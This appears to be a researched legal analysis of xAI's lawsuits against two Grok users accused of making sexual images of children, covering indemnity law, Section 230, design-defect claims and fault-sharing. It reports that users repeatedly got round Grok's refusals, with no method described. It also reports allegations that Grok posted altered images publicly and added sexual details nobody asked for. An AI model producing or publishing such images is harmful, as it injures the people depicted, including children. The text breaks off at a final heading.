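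The court may well pause the lawsuit, because both men face criminal charges over closely related conduct. Anything Harwood says in the Texas case could help prosecutors in South Carolina. He can refuse to answer to avoid incriminating himself, but a civil court, unlike a criminal one, may hold his silence against him. Judges sometimes suspend a civil lawsuit until the criminal case is over to spare a defendant this choice. That would delay a decision on defence costs, possibly by a year or more.

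xAI could also win by default. A man who is already paying for a criminal defence, or who is in jail, may not hire a second lawyer to fight xAI. If he never answers, xAI can ask for judgment without a trial. The court would then generally accept the company's factual allegations as true, but it would still have to decide whether they entitle xAI to what it wants. A default judgment would be weak evidence of how xAI's argument would fare if a defendant contested it.

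No verdict had been reported in the criminal cases either. The last known steps were Bloodworth's not-guilty plea on 20 July and the announcement of the eight counts against Harwood in March. The coverage of xAI's suit does not say how Harwood has pleaded. No ruling, settlement or trial date had been reported in the Arkansas families' suits, so the legal bill that xAI wants Bloodworth to pay was probably still growing.

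## Can a user be made to pay xAI's defence costs?

A court could make a user pay some of xAI's defence costs, but probably not all of them. Texas law governs the contract, and under it a company that wants someone else to pay for claims about its own negligence must say so expressly in the contract. xAI's indemnity clause doesn't mention negligence, which is one of the victims' main accusations against the company. xAI has a better chance of recovering its costs for claims that rest on the user's conduct, such as invasion of privacy. Even then, few individuals could pay the legal bill for a case of this size.

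### The clause and its versions

In its complaint against Harwood, xAI quotes a clause that Techdirt reproduces. Under the clause, the user promises to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the company against other people's claims and the resulting losses and costs, including reasonable lawyers' fees. Defending the company means taking on its legal defence, or paying for it, while a lawsuit is still running. The promise applies to anything "in any way related to" the user's access to Grok, the content they put in or get out, or their breaking the terms or the law. The clause's examples of third-party claims include privacy violations and "harm caused by content you generate or distribute".

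The consumer terms xAI published before and after Harwood's alleged use share a different wording of the promise. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect from 10 April, requires the user to cover claims, losses and legal fees "arising from or related to your use of the Service and Output", from the user's input, or from any violation of the terms. An earlier edition contains the same sentence.

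The edition most relevant to Harwood came between those two. xAI replaced its June 2025 terms in early November, according to Zhu (2025) in *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*. Harwood allegedly used Grok from 8 December to 18 February. Zhu, who works for a company that tracks changes to web pages, describes new rules on where and when users can sue but no change to the indemnity. Either xAI changed the clause for a few months and restored the old text by April, or it quoted a different document in its complaint. Anyone defending Harwood has good reason to ask xAI for the November text. The April edition more likely applies to Bloodworth, because the AI Incident Database dates his alleged conduct to 22 April.

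This kind of confusion extends beyond xAI. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which compares AI companies' terms, criticises the companies for updating them at random intervals.

The mismatch may not change the outcome, since both wordings are broad and neither mentions negligence. The editions from before and after the alleged use also both choose Texas law. In October 2026 the company, by then contracting as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), issued a new *Terms of Service* (2026) that kept the indemnity almost word for word. The company made its rules on governing law and courts retroactive but not the indemnity, so it should have to rely on the version of the indemnity that the user accepted.

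### Did the user agree to it?

xAI has to prove that a contract exists before it can enforce one. For online terms, American courts generally ask whether the website gave users reasonably conspicuous notice and whether the user did something that clearly showed agreement, as a federal appeals court put it in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A checkbox beside a link to the terms usually passes. A faint link at the bottom of a page often fails.

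xAI is already arguing about this in California, though over X's terms and with people who say they are victims. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes a proposed class action that xAI wants to move to Texas. The company says that three plaintiffs with X accounts clicked "Got it" on an update notice, twice each, and kept using the network. Their lawyers reply that xAI has produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and hasn't specified which plaintiff saw which. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that courts are inconsistent about updated terms and that "the details of how the user interface appears matter a ton".

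The user suits should be easier for xAI on this point. Stanciuc reports that Harwood allegedly opened multiple accounts with xAI itself. If he opened them in or shortly before December 2025, he would have encountered the November terms when he signed up. xAI would then not need to show that he accepted a later update, though it would still have to show the screen he saw.

Where he used Grok also matters. Under the April terms, as under the earlier edition, "use of Grok on the X platform is not governed by these Terms", and people who use it there must accept X's terms instead. If some of the alleged images came from Grok on X, xAI needs a separate argument for those.

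Using a false name doesn't release a user from the contract. Whoever clicks to accept the terms is bound by them, whatever name he gives, and when one side has deceived the other, normally only the deceived side can cancel. xAI's terms also require accurate registration details, so a false identity would be another breach.

The terms bar anybody whom xAI has previously removed from the service, and anybody without a valid contract. A defendant who came back under a second name after a ban might therefore argue that he had no contract the second time, and so never promised to pay. A judge is unlikely to let him benefit from his own deception.

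A more practical problem with the false names is that xAI has to prove each account was the defendant's, for example through payment details, internet addresses or devices that the police seized. The terms make users responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, but this helps xAI only after it has shown whose account it was.

Harwood and Bloodworth are adults, but Grok accepts users from age 13, and minors can generally cancel their contracts. Under the October 2026 terms, the parent of a minor who uses Grok also accepts the terms and is responsible for all of the child's use. A parent might have to indemnify xAI for something a teenager did, if a court accepted that the parent had agreed to the terms.

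### Claims about xAI's own negligence

The most serious obstacle is the express negligence rule, which the Texas Supreme Court set out in *Ethyl v. Daniel Construction* (1987). A construction contractor's employee was injured while working for Ethyl and sued Ethyl for negligence. Ethyl wanted the contractor to cover the loss under an indemnity clause about damage arising from the contractor's work. The court refused, holding that a party who wants indemnity for its own negligence must say so specifically in the contract.

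xAI's natural answer is that it isn't asking for cover for its own negligence. It calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", in the words that Tech Brew quotes from the complaint, and so treats the user as the real cause of the harm. *Ethyl* largely closes off that answer, because the court applied the same rule to cases where both parties were at fault. If a victim says that a user made the image and that xAI carelessly let him, xAI needs express words to pass on the part of the claim about its carelessness.

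Seven years later the court applied the rule to legal costs. In *Fisk Electric v. Constructors* (1994), an injured worker sued a general contractor for negligence, and the contractor asked its electrical subcontractor to pay for the defence. The contractor argued that it should get its costs if it was found not to have been negligent, because the subcontractor would not then be covering it for its own negligence. The court disagreed, because the duty to pay depended on what the worker had claimed, not on whether the claim was true. If an indemnity does not cover a negligence claim, there is no duty to pay for defending one.

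xAI could defeat a victim's negligence claim completely, prove that its safeguards were sensible, and still be unable to make the user pay its defence costs.

The court extended the rule to strict liability in *Houston Lighting & Power v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1994). Under strict liability, a defendant such as the maker of a defective product can owe damages without having been careless. The teenagers in the California class action plead both negligence and defective design, so the rule would exclude much of that kind of lawsuit from the indemnity.

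xAI's best reply is that victims also make other claims. *Ethyl* doesn't demand special wording when a company wants cover for somebody else's wrongdoing. If a family sues for invasion of privacy because a man fed their child's photograph to Grok, and argues that xAI has to answer for what he did, an ordinary indemnity clause can cover that. The wording in the Harwood complaint even mentions privacy and the right of publicity by name. But a privacy claim can also be about xAI's own conduct, for instance when Grok itself posted the altered picture publicly on X. Then the company is again asking the user to pay for something that xAI did.

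Most victim suits will mix these claims, and some legal work will serve more than one of them. *Tony Gullo Motors v. Chapa* (2006), another Texas Supreme Court decision, is a rough guide to dividing the fees. A party that can recover its legal fees on some claims but not on others has to separate the two sets of fees, except for work that served both kinds of claim. A judge who took that approach might let xAI charge for a witness interview it needed for both the privacy and negligence claims, but not for an expert report on filter design it needed only for the negligence claim.

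xAI could also try to go round the indemnity clause. It is suing for breach of contract, and it could say that victims' lawsuits were a foreseeable result of the breach, so the cost of defending them is part of its damages. Texas courts have traditionally been unwilling to award the legal fees of one lawsuit as damages in another, and the state's appeals courts disagree about the exceptions. A judge might also see this as a way of getting what *Ethyl* denies.

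xAI could more easily recover its legal fees for suing a user. A Texas statute lets a party that wins damages for breach of contract recover its reasonable attorneys' fees for that case. So if xAI wins damages from Harwood, he might have to pay its fees for suing him, whether or not he has to pay for its defence against victims.

Applying the law of the defendants' home states would not help xAI much, because courts in Arkansas and South Carolina also require clear and unequivocal language before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

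### "Clear and conspicuous"

xAI describes its indemnity provision as "clear and conspicuous". The last word probably refers to *Dresser v. Page Petroleum* (1993), a dispute about a damaged well in which the Texas Supreme Court considered provisions in ordinary type on the back of a work order. It held that a clause shifting responsibility for a party's own negligence must be noticeable as well as express. The test is whether a reasonable person ought to have seen it. Capital letters, larger print or a contrasting colour usually suffice.

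In xAI's April terms the clause is a single sentence in ordinary type under the heading "Indemnity". The disclaimer of warranties just before it and the limit on xAI's liability just after it are both in capitals. A reader skimming the page would notice those two clauses but could easily miss the one that makes the user pay xAI.

xAI can point to the heading, and to the fact that the sentence stands by itself. It can also try to show that the user actually knew about the clause, because the court confirmed in *Storage & Processors v. Reyes* (2004) that actual knowledge can make up for small print. xAI says that Grok repeatedly refused Harwood's requests. That may show he knew he was breaking the rules on content. It does not show that he knew he had promised to pay xAI's lawyers.

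Winning the argument about print would not be enough for xAI, because *Dresser* added a requirement to *Ethyl* without replacing it. A clause that never mentions negligence still fails for negligence claims, however prominently it is printed. xAI could fix this for future users with a few words. In its October 2026 terms, it added "tort (including negligence)" to the limit on its own liability but left the indemnity unchanged.

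### Fairness to consumers

*Ethyl*, *Dresser* and *Fisk* were all disputes between businesses, which could read a contract and insure against the risk. A Grok user who clicks through a sign-up screen has at least as strong a claim to fair warning.

The terms limit what xAI can owe a user to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater, but they put no limit on the user's promise to cover xAI's costs. That promise also applies to people who haven't misused the product. Suppose someone asks Grok an innocent question about a local politician, Grok produces a false claim that the politician committed a crime, and the politician sues xAI for defamation. Read literally, the clause would make the person who asked the question pay for xAI's defence.

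Texas judges can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but the test is hard to meet. In *In re Poly-America* (2008), the state's Supreme Court asked whether a provision was too one-sided to enforce, given the circumstances when the parties made the contract. A term isn't unconscionable just because one side wrote a standard form and the other had to take it or leave it.

xAI has a decent answer here. It is not suing the person with the innocent question. It is suing men whom it accuses of deliberately getting round safeguards to make sexual images of children, and a judge may see little unfairness in holding such a person to his promise. The defendants can reply that the test looks at the contract as it stood at sign-up, before anyone knew how the user would behave. Unconscionability alone probably would not save either man.

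Both the earlier terms and those of October 2026 exempt consumers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland from the indemnity. Someone in Greece who used Grok's own app for private purposes in August 2026 had therefore not agreed to indemnify xAI. EU law on unfair terms is also stricter than Texas law. A standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's point of view and found new concerns about responsibility and liability.

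### Liability under child-exploitation laws

Courts also refuse to enforce some indemnities because enforcing them would undermine the law that created the liability. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), a federal appeals court would not let a securities underwriter that knew of a misleading statement pass its liability to the company whose shares it was selling. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), another appeals court stopped a property developer from making its architect pay for violations of disability-access law. The developer had its own duty to comply, and would have had less reason to take care if it could pass on the liability.

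A victim could make the same argument about Masha's Law. The federal crimes it covers generally require knowledge. If a jury found that xAI had knowingly committed one, a court would very likely refuse to make a customer pay for the company's own serious wrongdoing.

It is less clear whether *Ethyl* applies to claims under the trafficking statute. That statute applies to businesses that profited from a venture they knew, or should have known, involved trafficking. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so a user could invoke *Ethyl*, but xAI could answer that a claim under a federal statute is not a negligence claim. No court is known to have decided whether a company can use a consumer contract to shift liability under either law.

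xAI's argument is strongest where it wins. If a jury clears the company, making the user pay for the defence takes no money from the victim's award, because there is none, and doesn't reward a company that broke the law. But xAI did not limit its request to lawsuits that it wins.

### Can a court decide yet?

A federal court can declare the parties' rights only in a dispute of "sufficient immediacy and reality", as the US Supreme Court put it in *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007). Under a related Texas rule, a claim for indemnity matures when the liability of the party seeking indemnity has become fixed and certain, as the Texas Supreme Court held in *Ingersoll-Rand v. Valero Energy* (1999).

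Those rules make the request against Harwood look premature, since nobody was known to have sued xAI over his alleged images when xAI filed. xAI can answer that it wants only a ruling on who would pay if such lawsuits come. It can also separate the promise to defend from the promise to indemnify. Courts can usually decide a duty to defend without waiting for a verdict, but they do so by comparing the victim's complaint with the contract, so a victim must sue first.

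There is at least one against Bloodworth, so a judge could make the comparison now. The result might not favour xAI, because the Potts firm has publicly said that its cases focus on the companies' conduct. The more a complaint concentrates on how xAI built Grok, the more of it the express negligence rule is likely to exclude.

xAI still has a reason to sue early. In the April 2026 terms, xAI and the user both agree to bring any state-law claim within two years of the events behind the dispute. If those events are the making of the images, xAI's time to claim against Harwood runs out by February 2028. Victims may have much longer, because suits under Masha's Law have had no deadline since 2022. Someone who discovers an image of herself in 2035 could still sue xAI, when xAI might be too late to claim from the user. xAI could argue that the relevant event is the victim's lawsuit, but a declaration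 obtained now would be safer. This may partly answer Masnick's question about what xAI hoped to get from the indemnity.

### The criminal charges

Even a basic admission by either man, such as that an account was his, could help xAI prove the contract and prosecutors prove the crime. If he stays silent instead, a civil court is allowed to hold that against him, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976).

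Federal judges in Texas deciding whether to pause a civil case consider, among other things, how far it overlaps with the criminal one, whether a grand jury has indicted the defendant, and how much delay would harm the plaintiff. The overlap is large in both user suits. xAI would have trouble showing that delay harms it much, at least over Harwood, because it hasn't incurred the costs it wants to recover.

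xAI has itself asked for a pause elsewhere. In the San José class action it wants the judge to halt the case during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED. A federal statute requires courts to suspend a child's suit for damages while a criminal case about the same events is pending. That statute doesn't cover a company's contract claim, so xAI can ask to stop a victim's suit and still press its own against a user without contradicting itself in law. A judge might nevertheless wonder why only one of them should wait.

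A criminal conviction would make it much easier for xAI to prove a breach, because a defendant usually can't deny in a civil suit what the jury had to find to convict him. A guilty plea has a similar effect in most circumstances. xAI would still have the same difficulties with the indemnity, because a criminal court doesn't decide whether an online contract covers a company's negligence.

### Earlier attempts to make users pay

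No American court is known to have ordered a consumer to pay a platform's defence costs under a clause like xAI's. Such indemnities are common in online terms, but companies have rarely tried to enforce them against individuals. One reason is that most individuals can't pay. Another is that the company might lose, and a published ruling against the clause would weaken it everywhere.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, observed that users regularly break AI companies' terms, and that the companies had suspended accounts but had not sought money or court orders to enforce those terms. They thought the restrictions might be hard to enforce, mainly because copyright probably doesn't protect much of what AI models produce. That reason has little bearing on a promise to pay for harm to a third person. But they were right that courts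 had hardly tested the terms. Brittain called the Harwood suit one of the first by an AI company against a user over explicit material.

Other online businesses have sued individual users for money. In 2021 the games company Roblox sued a YouTuber it had banned, alleging harassment and threats, and asked for $1.65 million. They settled two months later for $150,000. The settlement shows that a platform can get money from an individual user, but no judge ruled on whether he owed it. Roblox was also suing mainly over harm to itself, not the cost of defending lawsuits by other people.

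xAI's own earlier attempt was against somebody who said Grok had harmed her. When Ashley St. Clair sued in January 2026 over deepfakes of herself, xAI filed a countersuit in Texas, claiming that she had broken user terms requiring lawsuits to be filed there. It asked for an unspecified sum of money, as UNB reported. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms did not apply, because she was suing over images that others had made of her and not over her own use of the platform. That dispute is about where she may sue. Harwood and Bloodworth can't make her argument, since xAI is suing them over what they allegedly did with Grok themselves.

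### What xAI could collect: an invented example

In an example with invented figures, xAI spends $2 million defending a lawsuit by one victim and settles it for $3 million. Of the legal bill, $900,000 goes only to claims about negligence and design, $500,000 only to claims about the user's invasion of privacy, and $600,000 to work that serves both. The user has $200,000 that a creditor can reach.

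| How the court reads the clause | What the user owes | Most that xAI can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Full width: legal costs and settlement | $5 million | $200,000, or 4% |
| Legal costs only, all of them | $2 million | $200,000, or 10% |
| Legal costs of the privacy claims, including shared work | $1.1 million | $200,000, or 18% |
| Legal costs of the privacy claims alone | $500,000 | $200,000, or 40% |
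| No cover, because every claim concerns xAI's own fault | Nothing | Nothing |

The user may owe nothing on the negligence claims. To recover any of the settlement, xAI would also have to show that the settlement was reasonable and decide how much of it went to each claim.

The amount the user would owe differs by millions of dollars across the first four readings, but xAI would collect the same sum under each because he would owe more than he has. That sum is at most $200,000, before xAI pays for its own suit against him. If the suit cost $150,000, xAI would be left with $50,000, or 1% of a $5 million loss, unless the user could also pay those fees.

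Harwood's and Bloodworth's assets have not been reported. Both men have criminal defences to pay for, and a court could order either to pay restitution to victims if he is convicted. Home insurance rarely covers deliberate or criminal acts. The law also protects some property from creditors, including Social Security benefits and, within limits that vary by state, a home.

A user could also file for bankruptcy, which normally cancels contract debts. xAI would surely invoke the exception for debts from "willful and malicious injury", but in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) the US Supreme Court limited that exception to people who intended the injury itself, not just the act that caused it. A user who set out to make illegal pictures may not have intended to cause xAI legal costs, so the exception might not apply.

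## Would winning against a user protect xAI from the victims?

Winning against a user would protect xAI only a little. A judgment against Harwood or Bloodworth wouldn't bind the victims, who could still sue xAI and collect from it. Proving that a user deliberately defeated Grok's safeguards might help xAI, because a jury in a victim's case could then put most of the blame on him. By early December 2026, the press had reported no American ruling on whether xAI is liable for Grok's images.

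### The "neutral tool" argument

xAI makes the argument itself in its complaint against Harwood, where it calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". On this view Grok resembles a camera or a photo-editing program. The user chooses the photograph, asks for the change and decides what to do with the result, so he made the picture and should answer for it.

The company has made a similar argument elsewhere. The Labour MP Jess Asato is suing in London over sexualised images of herself. In a defence dated 29 October, the company argued that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. After Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, X's safety team said users had deliberately got round the safeguards, according to *Two states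 are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

Commentators infer that xAI sued users to protect itself from victims, though the company does not say so in the published accounts. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's xAI is trying to sue its way out* (2026) describes the company as "seemingly hopeful" that an early win would free it from liability for supposedly user-generated content. Stanciuc observed that the Harwood suit produces a defendant other than xAI while several courts are considering whether xAI should be one. Masnick objected in Techdirt that xAI's complaint leaves out the company's own part in building and promoting the tool.

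xAI has openly used the Harwood suit as a defence against a state government, though. On 27 July it sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. One of its objections, according to Fortune (2026), is that the law has no safe harbour for companies that make good-faith efforts to prevent such images. Ars Technica reports that xAI cited its suit against a user as proof that it was already doing all it could to punish bad actors.

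That did not persuade Judge Donovan Frank to suspend the law. In an order quoted in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026), he described the ban as a response to the state's view that acting against users once the pictures are in circulation "is not enough". He was deciding whether the law could stay in force during the case, and he left the free-speech questions for later. But the legislature's reasoning, as he described it, also applies to xAI's suits against users, since xAI can sue them only after they have made the images.

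### Who is bound by a judgment against a user

A court decision normally binds only the people who took part in the case. In the leading authority, *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), two enthusiasts wanted the same government records about an old aircraft. The first sued and lost. The second then sued with the same lawyer, and the lower courts threw out his case because they found that the first man had in effect represented him. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It allowed a few exceptions to the rule, for instance where somebody had agreed to be bound by the first case or had secretly controlled it.

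None of the exceptions obviously covers a child whose picture a user gave to Grok. Her lawyers would have had no chance to question xAI's engineers in the user suit, and the user has little reason to argue her case. Because the Harwood suit is a contract case under Texas law, a later court might apply Texas rules on this point. However, the constitutional right to a hearing imposes much the same limit.

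xAI does not have that protection, because it is a party to both kinds of case. Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a company that has fought over an issue and lost can sometimes be barred from disputing it again with a new opponent. If a Texas judge found that Grok's safeguards were feeble, victims could try to hold xAI to that finding. The risk is small, because a court can decide whether Harwood broke a contract without judging the safeguards, and only findings that were necessary to the result count.

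A win over a user would also have limited value as evidence in a victim's lawsuit. Federal courts generally treat an earlier civil judgment as hearsay if a party offers it to prove what happened, but they make an exception for convictions for serious crimes. A guilty verdict in South Carolina might therefore help xAI more against a victim than a victory in its own case against the user. The verdict would still prove only what the jury had to find, and a conviction for possessing an image does not establish how the defendant got Grok to make it.

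### What the indemnity leaves untouched

An indemnity determines who pays in the end. If a victim wins $1 million from xAI and another court orders the user to reimburse the company, the victim still collects from xAI, whether or not the user can pay.

An indemnity against damages is useful to xAI only if it might have to pay a victim. xAI can seek one without admitting fault, because American courts let a company argue that it owes nothing and, in the alternative, that somebody else should reimburse whatever it does owe. The promise to pay defence costs can matter even if xAI wins every victim's suit, but neither promise gives xAI a defence against a victim's claim.

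The complaint against Harwood could also help victims, because a party's own statements in one case are usually admissible against it in another. xAI could explain or contradict its statements, but a jury would still hear them. In passages that Stanciuc and Techdirt quote, xAI alleges that Harwood used Grok to "convert non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit images" and "manipulated Grok to create CSAM". If one of his alleged victims sued, xAI would find it hard to argue that Grok had not produced the pictures. Its figure of 73,604 reports to NCMEC would also help show that it knew how often people tried to misuse the product.

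The London defence makes xAI's position more awkward. The company says there that it removed the images of Asato that broke its rules. It argues that reasonable viewers would see the others as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, according to Claims Journal. In Texas, it writes of "profound and lasting harm" to the people in Harwood's alleged images. The two positions can be reconciled, since the London argument concerns pictures of an adult politician that stayed online and the Texas images include alleged CSAM. But a victim's lawyer could still question the company's witnesses about the difference.

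### Causation and shares of fault

A negligent company can sometimes escape liability if another person's deliberate crime was the real cause of the harm. xAI's account of Harwood is designed to support this argument. xAI says that Grok refused his requests and that he kept trying under false identities until he got what he wanted.

The defence usually fails if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door can't put all the blame on the burglar. Victims would say that sexual misuse was the obvious danger of an image editor with a "Spicy" setting. St. Clair called the damage "completely foreseeable" in her interview with Fortune. In a July court filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) cited a Wired report that SpaceX had listed "Spicy" mode as a risk in its share-sale documents. Presenting more evidence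 of users attacking its safeguards would also make it harder for xAI to argue that it couldn't have expected another user to do so.

xAI has better prospects when a jury divides the blame. In California each defendant owes only its own percentage of the damages for distress and similar harm, and the jury can assign a percentage to somebody who isn't in the lawsuit. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's car park sued the bar over poor security. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the man himself, and the bar owed only a fifth of his damages for pain and suffering.

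Most of the harm in the Grok cases is distress, so such a split could save xAI a lot of money. If a jury valued a victim's distress at $1 million and put 80% of the fault on the user, xAI would owe $200,000. That would be worth far more to xAI than an indemnity, because xAI would owe less without having to collect from the user. Texas has a similar rule, except that a defendant more than 50% at fault can be made to pay the whole sum.

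But xAI can ask for this division in the victim's own lawsuit without suing the user separately. A separate suit might add evidence, such as account records, data from the user's devices and perhaps his testimony, although a man facing criminal charges is likely to stay silent. However, California's Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that a defendant who intentionally did wrong can't use the rule to reduce what it owes. Masha's Law also lets a victim choose a fixed $150,000 instead of proving her losses, and it doesn't provide for dividing that amount by fault.

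### Does Grok create images or host them?

Section 230, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people generally can't sue X over what a stranger posts there. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces part of a ruling that applied the law to claims against X over commercial pornography that users had posted without permission.

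Under the statute, a service is not protected for material it is responsible for creating or developing "in whole or in part". In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a website that matched people with flatmates. The site made users state their sex and family situation and then filtered listings by the answers, which allegedly broke housing law. The court held that the site was not protected for doing this, but was protected for whatever users chose to write in a blank comments box. It asked whether the site had materially contributed to what was unlawful or had only offered "neutral tools".

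xAI's wording in the Harwood complaint resembles that test, probably on purpose. Nothing in a contract claim against a user requires the company to prove that Grok is neutral. The phrase is more useful in cases where xAI is the defendant.

xAI can argue that everything illegal about a picture came from the user, who supplied the photograph and asked for the sexual content. Grok only carried out the instruction, as photo-editing software would. The user's request is certainly information from somebody else.

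The victims' stronger reply is that the user supplied an ordinary photograph and a few words, and Grok generated the sexual image. Someone using photo-editing software has to draw or assemble the picture himself, but Grok generates the details of the body for the user.

Some of Asato's allegations would strengthen this reply. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*, she says that one video included elements no user had requested, and that xAI told Grok in its standing instructions that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content". She also says the company has admitted rewriting users' requests to add graphic details, then publishing the results from an account it controls. English courts don't apply Section 230, but American victims could look for the same evidence to show that Grok added sexual details nobody asked for, and so that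 the user was not their only source.

Publishing an image is a separate act from generating it. Hendrix (2026) recounts that the woman who brought the January class action posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and Grok publicly posted an altered version the next day. If another user copies and reposts such a picture, X can invoke Section 230 for the repost as usual. The first post is much harder to describe as someone else's speech, because it came from Grok's own account.

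Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a newer allegation, made in a proposed class action, that xAI reused abusive outputs to train Grok. The plaintiffs would have to prove this, but their claim is about how xAI built the model, which no user controls.

A ruling that Harwood created the alleged images would not settle whether Section 230 protects xAI from the victims' claims. The statute covers those responsible only "in part", so he and xAI could both be creators of the same picture. This is the main weakness in suing a user to support a Section 230 defence.

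Some claims might survive even if a court treated Grok's output as user content. Congress made an exception in 2018 for certain sex-trafficking claims, but in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, plaintiffs must show that the company itself broke the criminal trafficking law. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over X's alleged delay in reporting a video of two boys to NCMEC. The Wyoming plaintiff, who accuses xAI of sending an incomplete report and withholding information from investigators, may be able to rely on that decision.

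In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) identified the Tennessee teenagers' suit as a possible test of the law. In *Defective by Design*, Baldocchi treats Section 230 protection for generative AI companies as the usual position, but courts developed that protection in cases about material people had posted. xAI will probably have trouble convincing a judge that it only hosted images Grok generated.

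### What the maker could have prevented

In their design claims, the victims treat Grok as a product and argue that xAI should have built it differently, which avoids the question of who typed the request. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which opened the January case, calls Grok "xAI's product" in its first sentence. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses xAI of failing to add safeguards although it knew of the danger.

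St. Clair began her lawsuit in New York, where a plaintiff must show that the product was not reasonably safe as designed and that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. As Baldocchi explains, the jury weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers. If Texas law governs her case, she would also have to prove that a safer alternative design was available.

Two New York cases about machines suggest that xAI's liability to victims could depend heavily on what a user did to Grok's safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand was injured. The maker was not liable, because its customer had altered a machine that was safe when sold. In *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), the owner of a digging machine had removed a plastic safety shield after it wore out, and a teenager lost her arm. The maker lost,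 because the jury could find that a shield that failed in normal use was badly designed.

xAI would compare Harwood to the factory that cut the hole. His alleged victims would answer that he changed nothing in Grok. He typed requests into it, which is how everybody uses it, and on xAI's own account the shield eventually gave way.

The comparison helps xAI even less when the user didn't have to get around any safeguards. According to Claims Journal, Reuters found in early February that Grok still generated sexualised images after the January restrictions, even when users warned that the people shown had not consented. Many of the January images came from plain requests made in public on X, and a judgment that one man deceived Grok would do very little to show that it was deceived into making those.

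To prove that xAI could have done better, the teenagers can point to the safeguards they say its competitors use. They would also like to point to xAI's January restrictions, since the company introduced them within about two weeks. But federal rules stop plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove that the original design was defective, so as not to discourage companies from fixing things. The rules do allow such evidence if the company claims that the improvement wasn't feasible.

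The design claims also have weaknesses. Product liability law developed around physical injuries, and some judges may refuse to extend it to distress. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal judge allowed a mother to pursue design claims against a chatbot company after her son's death, for defects in the app but not for the ideas it expressed. xAI could argue that a generated picture is expression. No safeguard stops every misuse, and the refusals that xAI describes in the Harwood complaint are some evidence that it had taken precautions.

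The neutral-tool argument is less relevant to the cases brought by Virginia and Oregon. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two Democratic attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies. According to Popular AI, both states say the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also says that offering the tool with inadequate protection was itself an unlawful trade practice. If a company exaggerated how safe its product was, it made that statement itself, whatever users later did. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000.

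### Rulings up to December 2026

The rulings reported in the victims' American lawsuits concern emergency orders and where or when the cases should proceed. None decides whether Section 230 protects Grok, whether its design was defective or how much blame belongs to users.

In January a New York federal judge denied St. Clair's requests for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, but told xAI to explain why she shouldn't get such relief, Mealey's reports in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) lists Andrew L. Carter Jr. as the judge. In July the court refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas, holding that she had not shown she was likely to win her challenge in the federal appeals court in New York, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case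 Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

xAI lost a procedural fight of its own in California. On 28 September a federal judge refused to pause a class action over deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The company therefore has to keep defending the case there.

Judge Frank's September order in Minnesota came closer to the substance, although no victim was a party. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes his remark that a company that really feared such harm would have acted sooner. The state had argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that products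 like Grok Imagine themselves "generate" the material. The judge did not need to decide whether that makes xAI liable to the people depicted.

An Amsterdam court issued a ban against xAI in the Netherlands in March 2026, according to JURIST. Asato's request for an order forcing xAI to stop Grok from making images of her was still pending in London in November. In August, xAI was opposing St. Clair's request that a Texas court dismiss its suit against her, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. That dispute is over where she may sue, not who is responsible for the images.

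## How far did the strategy reach beyond these two users?

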